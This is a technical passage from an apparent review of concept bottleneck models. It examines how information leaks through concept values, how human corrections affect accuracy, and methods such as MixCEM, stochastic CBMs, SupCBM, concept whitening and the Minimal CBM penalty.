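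How much corrections help also depends on the label predictor's flexibility. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network in the X-ray models with a linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was similar. This was true even of the independent model, whose label predictor had learned from true ratings, so unfamiliar values can't be the reason. Koh and colleagues could not explain the result, but one possibility is that the grade depends non-linearly on the ratings, which matters more once the ratings are accurate.

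Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested joint logit models with incomplete concept sets, using the same percentiles. They kept 22 of the 112 bird attributes and 9 of the 85 attributes in AwA2, a set of animal photographs. Accuracy fell further with each round of corrections. Some leaky logit models improve with corrections when all 112 bird attributes are available. This fits with erasure, because a full set of true values can make up for the information that the corrections remove, while 22 attributes can't.

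### Corrections on hospital records and birds

Havasi and colleagues measured label accuracy as they corrected more and more concepts. They corrected related concepts together. The hospital record concepts were in five groups, one for each vital sign, and the bird concepts were in groups such as wing colour. The table gives the accuracy before any correction and the direction it then moved.

| Model | Hospital records, before | Birds, before | With corrections |
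|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 45.9% | 72.8% | Improved |
| Soft, sequential | 47.6% | 73.9% | Got worse |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 48.0% | 82.7% | Got worse |
| Hard | 46.6% | 79.5% | Improved |

The sequential and joint models deteriorated quickly as concepts were corrected, and they still made mistakes when they had the true value of every concept. The joint model was the most accurate of the four before any corrections, so someone who chose a model by label accuracy would have picked one that responds badly to them.

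Havasi and colleagues attribute this to the removal of leaked information. That can't be the whole explanation, because both concept sets are complete, so the true concept values give the label predictor all the information it needs. Any errors that remain after every concept is corrected must come from how the label predictor uses those values. Comparing the independent and sequential models supports this, since they differ only in their label predictors. Leakage may still be the underlying cause, because when a label predictor can rely on leaked information, training puts less pressure on it to learn what the concepts imply.

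The result for joint models doesn't hold everywhere. In the 2025 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a joint model that passed on probabilities improved from 71.0% to 98.0% on the birds when they corrected all 112 attributes. Stronger concept supervision doesn't seem to explain the difference. They used λ = 10 but applied it to the average loss per concept, which corresponds to about 10/112 ≈ 0.09 on the summed loss in Havasi and colleagues' formula. But they chose each model's settings by how well it responded to corrections on validation data, and the two papers used different image networks, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

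### Replacing every concept at once

Corrections are unusually informative when the concept set is complete. Informal experiments on the bird photographs made the task harder by keeping each photograph's own annotations instead of using the majority annotations for its species, so the annotations no longer determined the species. The table gives approximate accuracies with predicted concepts and after replacing all of them with annotated values.

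| Training | Predicted concepts | All concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Near 0% | 40–50% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Joint | 70% | 15% |

The replacement reversed the ranking of the models. The independent model had overfitted so badly that it was useless with predicted concepts, but its label predictor had learned directly from the annotations. Its accuracy of 40% to 50% after the replacement is therefore a rough estimate of how well the annotations alone can identify a species.

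This lets the joint model's loss of 55 percentage points be split into two parts. The first 20 to 30 points, from 70% down to the independent model's level, suggest that the joint model's concept values held information that the annotations lack. The other 25 to 35 points suggest that its label predictor couldn't make good use of the annotations. The split is approximate because the independent label predictor may not have learned the best rule either. The larger loss for joint training also fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that models with higher leakage scores tend to respond worse to corrections.

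In the same experiments, joint training changed concept values most, compared with sequential training, for attributes that were nearly always absent or, less often, nearly always present. The strength of this pattern varied considerably between models, but it suggests that these values may have carried much of the extra information. Someone who confirms that a bird lacks a rare attribute may therefore think she is changing nothing, when she could be overwriting a value that held much of that information.

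### Leakage poisoning

In an ordinary CBM, a correction erases the leaked information in a concept's value. In a model that passes on vectors or has a side channel, leaked information remains after the correction. This information helps on normal inputs, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that it can ruin predictions when the input differs from the training data, for example because the photograph is noisy. They call this leakage poisoning.

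A concept embedding model (CEM) shows how it happens. For each concept, the model computes one vector for "present", c⁺(x), and one for "absent", c⁻(x), and mixes them according to the predicted probability p̂:

ĉ = p̂ c⁺(x) + (1 − p̂) c⁻(x).

If a person says the concept is present, p̂ becomes 1 and the label predictor receives c⁺(x). This vector still depends on the image, so it can supply information that the concept set lacks. But if the image is noisy, c⁺(x) may be unlike any vector from training, and the person cannot correct that vector.

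An ordinary CBM avoids this problem because correcting a concept to "present" sets it to the same number for every image. Once someone has corrected all the concepts, the label predictor receives identical inputs for a clean photograph and a noisy copy. Correction therefore protects an ordinary CBM on unusual images, even though erasing the leaked information harms it on normal ones.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to images, changing up to 10% of each image's colour values to their minimum or maximum. A person can still recognise many of the concepts in such a picture. The table compares three models on the full set of bird attributes. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a network already trained to predict the label.

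| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

With all concepts corrected, the side channel raised the post-hoc model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points on clean images and lowered it by more than 33 points on noisy ones. The label predictor had the true value of every concept in both cases, so the drop must have come from the side channel.

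Removing such channels would lower accuracy when concepts are missing. With 22 bird attributes and clean images, a CEM reached 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore look for a model that uses the extra information without spoiling corrections. They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person supplies some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those concepts. This should hold for any test distribution, including noisy images.

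### MixCEM

Their own model, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), reduces the influence of the image when the model is unsure about a concept. Each concept has a fixed vector for "present", c̄⁺, and another for "absent", c̄⁻, which are the same for every image. The model adds a residual r⁺(x) or r⁻(x), computed from the image, and scales it by a gate:

c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p̂)) r⁺(x),

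and likewise for "absent". H(p̂) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. At p̂ = 0.99, the gate lets through 92% of the residual, at 0.9 it lets through 53%, and at 0.5 it lets through nothing. When a person marks a concept as present, the label predictor receives c⁺(x), with the gate still set by the model's original doubt. If that doubt was large, the result is close to the fixed vector, much as in an ordinary CBM.

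The gate relies on concept predictions being less certain for noisy images, so it would fail for an unusual image about which the model is confidently wrong. After training, MixCEM therefore rescales its concept probabilities on validation data to match its actual accuracy. This rescaling mostly improved corrections on noisy images.

Training also prepares the label predictor to work without the residuals. The loss is

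L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ_C L_C(p̂, c) + λ_P L_Y(f(c̄), y),

where c̄ contains only the fixed vectors, selected by the true concepts. The last term penalises wrong labels when every concept is correct and nothing leaks. During training, the model also drops residuals at random and sometimes replaces predicted concepts with true ones, so the label predictor becomes familiar with corrected inputs.

On clean images with 22 bird attributes, MixCEM reached 74.5%, about the same as the CEM. On the animal photographs with nine attributes, it was slightly behind (88.7%, against 90.1%). Its advantage appeared when people corrected concepts on unusual images. On noisy animal photographs, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their size and corrected all the concepts, its lead was up to about 20 percentage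 points. MixCEM was the only model of its kind that usually met the minimum standard on noisy images, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on the celebrity faces.

The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, especially with few corrections. The best possible classifier is unknown, so the researchers approximated it with a small network trained on true concepts, each hidden with a probability of 25%. Few training examples had most of their concepts hidden, so the network probably performs worse than the best classifier would when only a few concepts are known. The comparison is more reliable when most concepts are known.

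MixCEM doesn't always recover its clean-image accuracy when concepts are missing, since closing the gate also discards useful information. People can't correct a concept if noise has made it unrecognisable to them as well as to the model.

In another test, which used a quarter of the bird training data and 22 attributes, the researchers set λ_C to zero, so no loss term trained the model to predict concepts accurately. Corrections still raised label accuracy substantially, because the last term of the loss had trained the label predictor to infer labels from the true concepts, regardless of what the model predicted for them. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even when its concept predictions are poor.

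## Binary concepts and what they cost

If the label predictor receives only zeros and ones, small differences between concept values can no longer carry information that a person reading them would miss. Confirming that a dog has fur then usually doesn't change the predicted label, because the label predictor had already received a 1. Binary concepts also lower label accuracy, and most work on these "hard" models tries to recover it.

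### Training a hard model and averaging its predictions

Havasi and colleagues train the two parts of a hard model independently, so the label predictor learns only from true concepts. At test time, one option is to apply a threshold to each concept probability, as in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, but this discards the model's confidence. The average that Havasi and colleagues take over 200 random draws preserves it, because it approximates a sum over all possible concept vectors, each weighted by its probability:

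p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|c).

The exact sum has one term for every combination of zeros and ones, so it has about 4 million terms for the 22 hospital concepts and about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird concepts.

Such a model loses accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, because it cannot pass on information the concepts don't capture. In the majority example, with two of the three concepts named, its accuracy could not exceed 75%.

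Averaging predictions over sampled binary concepts also loses accuracy when the model treats correlated concepts as independent. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a furry mammal or a scaly reptile. A standard concept predictor gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, and both values are correct. But if the model draws the two concepts separately, a quarter of the draws have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither. The label predictor was never trained on such animals, so half of the predictions in the average are arbitrary.

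### Predicting concepts one after another

To avoid impossible combinations, Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction depend on the earlier ones:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) p(c₂|x,c₁) … p(c_k|x,c₁,…,c_{k−1}).

In an autoregressive concept predictor, each concept has its own small network, which receives the image features and the values of all earlier concepts. For the blurred photograph, the model might give "fur" a probability of 0.5 and sample a value for it. It would then give "scales" a probability of 0.02 if the sampled animal has fur and 0.98 if it does not, so almost every sample describes a possible animal.

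Corrections become harder to apply. If a person confirms the first concept, the later ones adjust automatically, but confirming "scales" has to change the prediction for "fur", which the model has already drawn. Havasi and colleagues solve this with importance sampling. They set each corrected concept to its true value in every draw, and then weight the draw by the probability that the model would have given to those values:

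w = Π p(ĉᵢ|x,c₁,…,c_{i−1}), over the corrected concepts i.

In the example, half the draws have fur and get a weight of 0.02, while the other half get a weight of 0.98. The weighted share of draws with fur falls from 50% to 2%, as it should for an animal with scales. The label prediction is the weighted average over the draws. This estimate becomes unreliable when a correction strongly contradicts the model, because only a few of the 200 draws then have much weight.

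### A binary side channel

When the concept set is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add unnamed binary units, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The concept predictor computes these units from the input, and only the label loss trains them. A random draw of 0 or 1 has no derivative, so they use the REINFORCE estimator, which increases a draw's likelihood more when the label predictor then gives the correct label a higher probability.

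The model can predict with or without this side channel. To predict without it, the model uses a small network to estimate the extra units from the concepts alone, then averages over those estimates. The prediction then depends on the input only through the named concepts. The same network supplies the numerator of the completeness score.

When Havasi and colleagues withheld some concepts during training, the model with the side channel predicted the label about as well as a joint soft model. Without the channel, its accuracy fell to that of a hard model that never had one. They conclude that the channel carries exactly the information that the soft model leaks. That is plausible, but two models can reach the same accuracy using different information.

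Making the extra units binary does little to limit them, since 100 bits are far more than enough to identify one of 200 species. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a direct route for leakage. Their advantage over soft concepts is that they keep the extra information separate, so a developer can measure it or switch it off. Corrections also remained effective. On the hospital records, they worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts, and on the birds they were weaker only when training included just one or two groups of concepts. These tests used ordinary photographs, whereas later work on leakage poisoning found that a side channel can spoil corrections on noisy ones.

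### What the accuracy comparison can support

Havasi and colleagues compared the models on both datasets with complete concept sets. Concept accuracy in this table is the share of test examples for which the model predicts every concept correctly.

| Model | Hospital, concepts | Hospital, label | Birds, concepts | Birds, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
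| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 1) | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1% of photographs, yet it identified 82.1% of the species. It could have got most attributes right, since a model that got 111 of the 112 right in every photograph would score 0% on this measure. The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues, with the same λ, averaged about 3.5 wrong attributes per photograph.

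On the bird data, the independent soft model reached a concept accuracy of 48.1% and the hard model reached 68.0%, probably because the hard model trained for longer. Havasi and colleagues trained the soft models for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), the hard model for 150 and the autoregressive one for 200. On the hospital records, where all of these models trained for 20 epochs, the independent soft model and the hard model both reached 38.7%. Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but leakage cannot explain the gap between these two models on the bird data, because both train the concept predictor on the same loss, without the label.

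The label accuracies for birds are also confounded because the soft models used a linear label predictor, while the hard ones used a network with a hidden layer of 200 units. Some of the hard model's lead over the independent soft model (79.5% against 72.8%) may come from this network and from better concept predictions.

Two comparisons on the hospital records are cleaner. Among the joint models, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduced concept accuracy by 6.6 points but left label accuracy almost unchanged, so the label predictor must have made up for the worse concepts with other information in their values. Autoregressive prediction raised concept accuracy by 2.3 points and label accuracy by 1.9 points over the plain hard model, with the same number of epochs. The autoregressive model even slightly outperformed the joint soft models on these records, and it responded best to corrections on both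 datasets.

These gains require more computation. An epoch on the hospital records took 27 seconds for the hard model, 173 for the autoregressive model and 309 for the autoregressive model with a side channel. On the birds, where the image network takes most of the time, the figures were 51, 83 and 84 seconds. Multiplying by the number of epochs gives a total training time on the birds of about 53 minutes for a soft model and 4.6 hours for the autoregressive one.

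### Modelling dependence with a covariance matrix

Autoregressive prediction is also slow at test time, because each draw has to go through the concepts in order. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the chain with a single distribution over all the concept logits. For each image, a network predicts a mean for every logit and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together:

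η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

The model draws a vector of logits η from this normal distribution, converts each logit into a probability, and uses that probability to draw a 0 or a 1. If "yellow body" and "yellow crown" have a high covariance, most draws contain both or neither.

A correction spreads to the other concepts through the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution. When a person corrects concept 1, the mean of concept 2 becomes

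μ₂ + (Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁)(η₁′ − μ₁),

where η₁′ is the new logit for concept 1. Suppose the model doubts that a warbler is yellow, with a mean logit of −0.5 for its body and −0.4 for its crown, both with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 0.8. If the person confirms the yellow body and η₁′ is 2.08, the crown's mean rises by 0.8 × 2.58 ≈ 2.06 to 1.66. A logit at the mean now corresponds to a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.40.

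The choice of η₁′ matters more here than in an ordinary CBM. With the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, the new logit can be lower than the one the model predicted, in which case confirming a yellow body would make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the logits that best fit the person's answers within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction, and allow changes only toward those answers. For a single concept, this limits the change to 2.58 standard deviations, which gives the 2.08 in the example. The label predictor receives a 0 or 1 for each corrected concept.

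They compared the model with three others over ten runs. The CEM passes on vectors, while the other models pass on binary values. Concept accuracy here is the average over individual concepts, so it is not comparable with the figures in the previous table. GPT-3 generated the CIFAR-10 concepts, and CLIP labelled which were present in each image.

| Model | Birds, concepts | Birds, label | CIFAR-10, concepts | CIFAR-10, label |
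|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 95.0% | 67.7% | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 95.3% | 69.2% | 85.3% | 68.9% |
| CEM | 95.1% | 69.6% | 85.1% | 72.2% |
| Stochastic | 95.2% | 69.9% | 86.0% | 71.7% |

Vandenhirtz and colleagues found no model clearly best before corrections. On CIFAR-10, the CEM had the highest label accuracy and the lowest concept accuracy. They take this as a possible sign of leakage, because the dataset's concepts are not enough to determine the label. The autoregressive model took 15 times as long at test time as any of the others.

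The stochastic model's advantage appeared when a person corrected its concept predictions, starting with those it was least sure about. Each correction also improved its predictions of related concepts, so its accuracy rose faster than that of the other models, especially over the first few corrections. Its uncertainty estimates were also more accurate than the joint hard model's, which helps in choosing which concepts to ask about.

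The drawback is the size of the covariance matrix. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the model has to predict the covariances as well as the expected concept values. The matrix has 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts and about 398,000 for the 892 concepts that Vandenhirtz and colleagues used with CIFAR-100. They also tested a simpler version with one matrix for the whole dataset, but it did better than the full version only on synthetic data in which the dependences were the same for every example.

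### Irrelevant binary concepts

The methods above assume that binary values prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues doubted this because random binary concepts predicted parity better than chance, and they wrote that leakage may always be an issue, whatever form the concepts take. Later papers have overstated this remark. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites earlier work as finding that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones. The results of Mahinpei and colleagues suggest the opposite, since soft random concepts outperformed hard ones at every number of concepts they tried.

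*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "hard information leakage" for cases where a model improves when it receives irrelevant binary concepts. Under the mutual-information definitions, this isn't leakage, because a label predictor that receives the true value of "the weighted ink in this image is below the cut-off" receives exactly what the concept describes. The problem is that the concept set means nothing to a person, and making the values binary doesn't fix that.

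Their model, SupCBM, restricts which concepts can count towards each class. GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". A fixed matrix I records which concepts belong to which class, and the score of class j is the sum of the predicted probabilities of its concepts:

l_j = Σ cᵢ Iᵢⱼ.

The model has no trained label predictor. The concept layer learns from a weighted sum of the concept loss (0.7) and the label loss (0.3). For each training image, CLIP picks the two best descriptions of each of five parts from the list for the image's class, so every image has ten concepts marked as present.

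Sun and colleagues argue that this eliminates leakage from soft values too. Concepts that two classes share add the same amount to both scores, so only the concepts unique to one of them can separate the classes. This argument holds for the sums, but it does not restrict what information the probabilities carry. A photograph of a cat from behind still has two descriptions of its eyes marked as present, because the annotations depend on the class and not on what is visible. The concept layer can match these annotations by recognising the cat from its fur, so that its value for "slit pupils" indicates the class "cat". Doing so also lowers the label loss.

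The argument also fails when one class has no unique concepts. Suppose one bird's concepts are a beak and wings, and another's are a beak, wings and a crest. Sun and colleagues expect equal scores for a photograph of the first bird. But if the probabilities of a beak, wings and a crest are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the scores are 1.80 and 1.85. The crested bird scores higher for every photograph, because the probability of a crest is always positive.

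SupCBM was about as accurate as a classifier trained directly on the image features.

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on image features | 86.4% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 84.1% |
| LaBo | 83.8% | 87.9% | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| SupCBM | 86.0% | 89.2% | 70.1% | 83.3% |

To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts step by step and treated a fast drop in accuracy as a sign of little leakage. After they removed the top 10%, a linear model with random concepts still had about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 90% on a set of flower photographs. SupCBM's accuracy fell faster than that of LaBo or a SupCBM variant with a trained label predictor. This test measures how widely a model spreads its information over the concepts. A model that encoded the label in a single concept value would lose its accuracy at the first removal and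 so appear free of leakage. The comparison also includes no hard CBM, and SupCBM itself adds up probabilities, so the results provide little evidence about leakage through binary values.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports reducing leakage in hard CBMs as well as other models. But it relies on the two impurity scores, and Parisini and colleagues found that both are well above zero for hard models in general.

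### Wrong binary values as a code

Parisini and colleagues write that hard CBMs cannot leak by definition. They define a hard CBM as one with binary concept values and independently trained concept and label predictors, and Havasi and colleagues define it the same way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also cite leakage as their reason for using binary values, but they train the two predictors jointly in both their stochastic model and the plain hard model, so the label loss adjusts the concept predictor.

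Binary values alone don't rule out leakage. Eight of them can take 256 combinations, enough to name 200 species. If every value is correct, they contain exactly what the true concepts contain, so a binary code has to consist of concept errors. Formally,

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ H(Ĉ|C),

and the right-hand side is zero when the true concepts determine the predicted ones, as they do in a model without errors.

A few wrong binary values are enough to leak class information. Suppose ten bird species have identical values for the 22 attributes in a reduced concept set. A model could predict every attribute correctly for one species and get a different attribute wrong for each of the other nine. As long as no other species has the resulting values, the label predictor can tell all ten apart. Only 9 of the 220 values are wrong, so average concept accuracy is still 96%, about what real models reach on birds.

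Joint training can favor such errors. In the cat and dog example, a model without a code has a label loss of 0.693. Suppose the model would normally give "tail" a probability of 0.85 but lowers it to 0.49 for dogs, so that a threshold turns it into 0. The concept loss for a dog rises by ln(0.85/0.49) ≈ 0.55, or 0.275 on average over cats and dogs, while the label loss can fall almost to zero. The code therefore lowers the joint loss for any λ below about 2.5. The limit for the soft code was about 200, so a threshold greatly narrows the range of λ that favors leakage, but experiments often use a λ of 1 or less, which is still within that range. The binary code is also easier to detect, because "tail" is wrong for every dog.

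Random draws also allow a code in which the concept probabilities would still give correct values if thresholded. Suppose "fur" has a probability of 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, and the label predictor gives "cat" a probability of 0.59 when it receives a 1 and zero when it receives a 0. Over many draws, the average predicted probability of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.59 ≈ 0.53 for cats and 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 0.47 for dogs, so the more probable label is right for every animal. The label predictor receives only zeros and ones, but its average output depends on the probability of drawing a 1. The training incentive for this code is weak, since the label loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.636.

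Whether jointly trained hard models use such codes in practice is an open question. Vandenhirtz and colleagues evaluated accuracy, corrections and uncertainty estimates, but not leakage. They found that once people had corrected nearly all the concepts, the autoregressive model matched or outperformed the stochastic one, which they attribute to the autoregressive model's independent training. This doesn't settle the question, because a label predictor would do worse with true concepts whether it had learned to use concept errors as a code or had only adapted to unreliable predictions.

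In sequential training, the concept predictor isn't trained to make errors that help predict the label, but the label predictor can still learn from errors that correlate with the label. If a model often misses the black wings of a species that lives in dark forests, a 0 for "black wings" becomes a clue to that species. The effect seems small when concepts are easy to predict. In the digit experiments of Lockhart and colleagues, predicting labels from hard concepts that never occurred in the data worked little better than guessing.

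An independently trained label predictor never learns such clues. It treats the forest bird as one without black wings and usually gets the species wrong, although a concept error can still help by accident. Hard concepts therefore cannot leak in independently trained models, in the sense that the label predictor cannot learn a code. In a jointly trained model, binary values make leakage harder but still possible, so a developer would have to check whether the model's concept errors predict the label.

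## Constraining soft concepts by architecture and training penalty

Thresholding concept predictions to binary values blocks most leakage but also discards the model's confidence. Other methods keep soft values and limit the information they can carry. Some reduce the dependence between values, some penalise information in each value beyond its concept, and some restrict when the label predictor can use soft values.

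### Uncorrelated values can still be dependent

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, replaces a normalisation layer inside an image network. It rescales the layer's outputs z so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated:

z′ = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the outputs and Σ their covariance matrix. A rotation then lines up one axis with each named concept, so that examples of the concept get their highest values along that axis. The remaining axes have no names and can hold whatever else the task needs.

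Zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. Let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let B = A². Their covariance is zero, because A³ averages to zero, but A determines B. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is the full entropy of B.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to tell whether a digit is below four. They aligned two of the layer's eight outputs with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and aligned none with "is a 3". In most runs only one of the two aligned outputs predicted its concept well, so they examined a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9. This run passed all three purity checks from the original whitening paper. Yet a small network given any one of the eight outputs could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, since each digit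 makes up a sixth of the images.

Besides the remaining dependence, they point to a mismatch in the purity checks. Each output is a grid of activations covering the image, but the checks reduce the grid to a single number. Their own test may instead overstate the leakage, because the final layer received only one average per grid and the label predictor could not use everything that the test network found. The explanation was still misleading, since the final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the label.

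Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between values instead of their correlation, if the concepts themselves are independent. They add that this isn't enough either. With four independent properties, one value could encode the first two and another the last two. Both values would then be impure even though they are independent of each other.

### Separating the concepts from a residual

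Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, apply the same idea to side channels, which they call residuals. They worry that a residual can duplicate the named concepts, so that the label predictor ignores the concept values and correcting those values has no effect.

They train the label predictor on true concepts together with the learned residual, and the label loss adjusts the residual but not the concept values. The concept values therefore have no incentive to develop a code. To keep the residual from copying the concepts, they compare three methods. The first whitens the concept and residual units together. The second adds a penalty on the squared covariances between concept units and residual units:

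Σ Cov(cᵢ, rⱼ)², over all i ≠ j.

The printed formula leaves out the pairs with i = j, so the third residual unit could copy the third concept without penalty. This is probably a mistake, since there is no reason to exempt those pairs.

The third method also covers non-linear dependence. A second network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the penalty is

E[log q(r|c)] − E[log q(r|c′)],

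where c′ comes from a different image. If an image's own concepts predict its residual no better than another image's do, the penalty is zero. It misses any dependence that q fails to learn.

Zabounidis and colleagues argue that correlation and mutual information are hard to interpret as measures of leakage, because nobody knows what level is low enough. They propose three interventions instead: supplying the true concepts, swapping in the concepts of another image, and replacing the residual with an arbitrary one. They use CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The only concepts are the groups, so the residual has to identify the class within a group. The table gives the accuracy expected when the replacement comes from a random image and the model made no mistakes before the swap.

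| Change | Residual holds only the position within the group | Residual holds the class, concepts ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from another image | 5% | 100% |
| Residual from another image | 20% | 1% |

In the first case, concepts swapped in from another image are correct only if that image belongs to the same one of 20 groups, and a swapped residual is correct only if that image has the same one of five positions. The concepts and the residual are independent and together determine the class, so separating them doesn't reduce accuracy here. It can elsewhere, because a missing attribute such as tail colour may be correlated with wing colour, and a residual that has to be independent of the wings can't represent the tail fully. Zabounidis and colleagues expect the largest losses when the concepts reveal almost nothing about the label, because the residual then has to supply nearly all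 the information about the label under a needless restriction.

### Auxiliary losses on shared features

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add two terms to the usual concept and label losses. The first trains an extra output to predict the label directly from the concept predictor's last hidden layer. This output is used only to shape that layer during training, and the final prediction still comes from the concepts.

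The second term, the concept orthogonal loss, acts on the same layer:

L = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|.

Here d₁ is the cosine similarity between the features of two examples that share a concept's value, d₂ is the similarity between the features of two examples that differ in it, and λ is a separate weight from the one in joint training. Minimising the loss pulls together the features of examples that share a value and pushes those of examples that differ towards right angles.

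The loss separates examples rather than concepts. All the concepts share one feature vector, so two birds with the same wings and different beaks count towards both d₁ and d₂. The loss doesn't prevent the value for "black wings" from varying with the beak. The extra label output may encourage leakage, since it adds information about the species to the layer from which the model computes its concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou want this effect, because they attribute the higher accuracy of joint training to label information in the concepts.

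On the CUB bird dataset, the extra output raised accuracy from 80.1% for a joint CBM to 83.6%, and the orthogonal loss raised it to 84.1%. An ordinary network reached 82.3%. These gains can't show whether leakage fell, because more leakage could also have produced them. The training of the final label predictor also affects leakage, and the paper gives two formulas for it. One trains the predictor on predicted concepts, which lets it learn a code, and the other trains it on true concepts, which doesn't.

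### A penalty on what a value holds beyond its concept

None of these methods limits what a single value may hold. Almudévar and colleagues do so directly in their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep the information it needs for some target and discard the rest. For concept i, this means keeping I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) high and I(Ĉᵢ;X) low. The model computes Ĉᵢ from the input alone, so the second quantity splits into two parts:

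I(Ĉᵢ;X) = I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) + I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ).

The first part is the information about the concept, which the value is supposed to have. Only the second part is unwanted. Adding the label gives the full objective, to

maximise I(Ĉ;Y) + β Σ I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) − γ Σ I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ).

The ordinary label and concept losses take care of the first two terms. The third is new, and γ sets its weight. Written out, it is

I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ) = E[log p(ĉᵢ|x) − log p(ĉᵢ|cᵢ)].

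The first distribution describes the value that the model gives to one image. The second describes its values over all images in which the concept is present, or all in which it is absent, and is too complicated to compute. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution q(ĉᵢ|cᵢ) and correct for the replacement:

I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ) = E[KL(p(ĉᵢ|x) ‖ q(ĉᵢ|cᵢ))] − E[KL(p(ĉᵢ|cᵢ) ‖ q(ĉᵢ|cᵢ))].

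KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. Dropping the last term therefore leaves an upper bound, which training can lower even when p(ĉᵢ|cᵢ) is unknown.

The remaining step is to choose the distributions. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output gᵢ(x), so p(ĉᵢ|x) is a normal distribution centred on gᵢ(x). For q they take a normal distribution of the same width, centred on mᵢ = 3 if the concept is present and mᵢ = −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their centres, so the penalty becomes

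½ (gᵢ(x) − mᵢ)².

In practice, then, the model learns to give every black-winged bird the same value, 3, and every other bird −3.

This argument depends on the noise. Suppose the outputs for "black wings" are 3.1 for one black-winged species and 2.9 for another. Without noise, the label predictor could tell them apart every time. Noise limits the information the value carries to ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. A code spread over many concepts is harder to suppress. If all 112 bird attributes differed by 0.2 between the two species, the label predictor could combine them and be right about 85% of the time, although the penalties would also add up.

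The bound also suggests that γ needs to be at least 1. Leaked information can't lower the label loss by more nats than the values carry, and the penalty is at least that large. With γ at 1 or above, leakage should therefore raise the weighted penalty by more than it lowers the label loss.

Some variation survives even then, because the penalty removes it only when the model can determine the concept. If the probability of black wings given a photograph is p, the output with the lowest expected penalty is 3(2p − 1), which is 2.4 at p = 0.9 and 0.6 at p = 0.6. A species that lives in dark forest and one that lives on open beaches would still get different values. The soft value therefore still carries the model's confidence and anything that correlates with it.

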